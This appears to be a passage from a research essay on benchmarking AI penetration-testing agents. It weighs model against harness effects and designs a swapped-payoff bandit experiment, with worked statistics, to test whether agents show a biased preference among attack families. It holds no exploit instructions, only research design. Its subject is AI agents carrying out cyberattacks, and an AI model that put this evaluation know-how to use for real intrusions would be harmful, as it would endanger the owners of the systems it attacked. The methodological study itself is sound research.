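In other kinds of work, the harness sometimes matters less. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks, each in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the model developer's own). The models ranked in the same order in every harness, and each model's best score out of three attempts varied by at most 0.035 across harnesses. But in Zhang and colleagues' much larger experiment, with over 52,000 runs, the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the task.

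*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier work in which weaker models were more sensitive to the harness. It also cites a training method that improved one model's score by 0.6 points in the model's own harness and 22.6 points in Codex. Training and harness effects can therefore overlap, since a model may do well in a harness partly because it has trained there.

Pasquini and colleagues have evidence about behaviour as well as success. In two tests, their program identified which of 15 models had written a text, such as a change request, 45 and 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 7 per cent of the time. Without training examples from the harness being tested, the program was still right 41 and 51 per cent of the time. A model's writing style therefore mostly stays the same in a new harness. In a separate test, they identified the harness in 92 per cent of runs, mainly from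 how it handled commands and passwords.

They conclude that the model affects what an agent does more than the harness does. That may be true of attack choices too, but a model could keep its writing style in a new harness and still choose different attacks. For now, the best guess is that the model usually matters more than the choice among good general-purpose harnesses. Nobody has measured how much of the difference between the five CyBiasBench agents comes from the model and how much from the harness.

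### An experiment with swapped payoffs

A better experiment would run every model in every harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) lists what to hold fixed when changing the harness, including the tasks, the model version, the amount of text the model can read and the time limit. Each harness keeps its own instructions, tool formats and retry rules. Researchers can then estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the model, the harness, the interaction between the two, and chance differences between repeated runs.

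In this experiment, the agent attacks two web applications that look the same. Each has many places to try attacks from family A and many to try attacks from family B, and the two families take equal effort. In the first application, each A place is vulnerable with probability 0.3 and each B place with probability 0.1. The second application swaps these probabilities. Every attempt uses a new place, so the agent can't run out of openings or exploit the same flaw twice.

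Lim and colleagues' own application, Vuln-Shop, would be a useful starting point. It has three levels of protection, but they used only the lowest. Researchers would have to change it to protect against each attack family separately.

The prompt states the whole scoring rule. The agent has 40 attempts, each success earns one point, failures lose no points, and trying both options earns no bonus. Before starting, the agent repeats the rule in its own words so the researchers can spot any misunderstanding. After each attempt, it sees the result and a running total for each option. The totals keep its past results available even if the harness shortens the history.

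Suppose an agent always makes 28 attempts at A and 12 at B. It can expect

28 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.1 = 9.6 successes

in the first application, and

28 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.3 = 6.4 successes

in the second. A chooser who knew the rates would always pick the better option and expect 12 each time.

Any fixed division of attempts between A and B would give the agent the same expected total of 16, because each attempt at A earns 0.3 in one application and 0.1 in the other, and each attempt at B earns the reverse. If the applications give no other clue about which option is better, an agent can beat 16 on average only by responding to its results.

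### A fair benchmark

As in any bandit task, the fair comparison is with a good learner that also starts without knowing the rates, not with the informed chooser, who can expect 24 successes in total.

Suppose a learner tries A and B once each, and repeats this until one succeeds and the other fails. From then on it always chooses the one that succeeded. In any pair of attempts, only the better option succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and only the worse one with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The learner therefore settles on the better option 79 per cent of the time (0.27/0.34), after an average of 5.9 attempts. Its expected number of successes is about

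5.9 × 0.2 + 34.1 × (0.79 × 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.1) = 10.0.

| Chooser | First application | Swapped application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always splits 28 to 12 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 16 |
| Simple learner | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20 |
| Knows the rates | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The fixed habit gets 8 fewer successes than the informed chooser, and not knowing the rates therefore accounts for half of that gap, at least for this learner. A learner that kept checking its decision could do slightly better. Researchers can also calculate the best possible result, but they must first specify what the learner initially believes about the rates.

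The researchers would learn little from the first application alone, because the fixed habit earns almost as much there as the learner does, and the learner makes about 75 per cent of its attempts at A, close to the habit's 70 per cent. After the swap, the learner's share of attempts at A drops to about 25 per cent, while the habit's stays at 70 per cent.

### Which results would show a bias

| Test | Result that supports bias | Result that supports a good choice |
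|---|---|---|
| Swap the success rates | The agent divides its attempts the same way | It moves towards the better option |
| Compare early and late attempts | It loses as much per attempt after plenty of feedback | Its losses shrink about as fast as a good learner's |
| Change the order or names of the options | Its late choices follow the order or the name | Its late choices follow the results |
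| Tell it which option to try | It can use both options equally well | It seldom succeeds with the option it avoids |

An early preference for the option listed first is harmless, because the agent has to start somewhere. If the agent still follows the list order after many failures, that is evidence of bias.

The researchers need the last test in the table because a lack of skill can look exactly like a bias. Suppose an agent succeeds at every open A place but at only one in five open B places. Its real success rates are 0.3 for A and 0.02 for B in the first application, and 0.1 and 0.06 in the second. Always choosing A is the best policy in both, but it makes the agent appear to ignore the swap. The researchers should therefore calculate the best choice from each agent's own success rates.

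If an agent has the skill and understood the goal but still fails the other tests in the table, its preference is a bias under the stated scoring rule. If the bias persists when the same model runs in other harnesses, the model is probably the source. If several models show the bias in one harness but not in others, the harness is probably the source. The researchers could also ask the agent at the end how often each option had worked. A wrong estimate that matched its choices would point to a cognitive bias, while a correct estimate would suggest a behavioural one.

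### Sample size and new environments

One session in each application would not be enough. The total for the fixed 28–12 habit has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so an agent with this habit would reach 20 or more by luck about 16 per cent of the time. Its average over ten pairs of sessions would reach 20 in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The learner described here can also have bad luck, settling on the worse option in about a fifth of its sessions.

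Real agents vary a lot between runs too. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges on each of two passes. It solved 59 challenges on both passes and 22 on only one.

Three models in three harnesses, with ten pairs of sessions for each combination, would take 180 sessions, as many as the free-choice part of CyBiasBench. If the tests are independent, testing nine combinations at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives a 37 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one false alarm. The researchers should use a stricter threshold or repeat any striking result in new sessions. They should also count sessions rather than single attempts, because attempts within a session influence one another.

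The researchers should also set aside some pairs of applications until they have made their predictions. These pairs should differ from the first ones in appearance, attack families and success rates, which could be 0.5 and 0.2. If an agent overuses database injection in the first applications, that habit should predict its choices in the new ones. If it doesn't, the researchers may have found a quirk of one website.

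New applications also reduce the chance that a model learned the answers in training. *Baselines Before Architecture* gave every challenge a new random flag for each run, so a memorised flag was useless. The paper warns that a model may still know how a public challenge works. A model may also know how a well-known practice site such as Juice Shop works.

### Do artificial environments say anything about real attacks?

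Critics may object that real attackers never meet two identical websites with fixed success rates, and evidence from Lin and colleagues supports this concern. On Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in a simpler harness, CyAgent. On the university network of about 8,000 machines, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. A researcher who had relied on Cybench alone would have concluded that the harness hardly mattered, although the network scores come from one run each with a 2025 model.

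An artificial experiment therefore can't show how often a bias affects real attacks or how much it harms the attacker's results. It can show whether an agent changes its choices when the payoffs change, which is very hard to learn on a real network because nobody knows all the payoffs. In Lin and colleagues' study, ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities between them, and only one or two people found each one, with a few exceptions. If an agent ignored part of that network, nobody could check whether it had missed something better, because there is no answer key.

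A result from the artificial test might still not carry over to realistic settings, where an agent could adapt better or worse than it did in the test. One agent may learn well from a running total and a clear score but stick with its favourite attack when feedback is slow and ambiguous. Another may ignore payoffs on an odd-looking test site but respond to them on software similar to what it saw in training.

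Researchers can test this objection by making the environment more realistic one step at a time. They could remove the running total, then let some attacks enable others, and finally use two isolated copies of an organisation's network, with different weaknesses repaired in each. Because they would know how the copies differed, they could still see whether the agent's choices changed accordingly. If an agent that ignored the swap in the simple test also kept attacking the repaired parts of the realistic copy, the objection would be much weaker for that agent.
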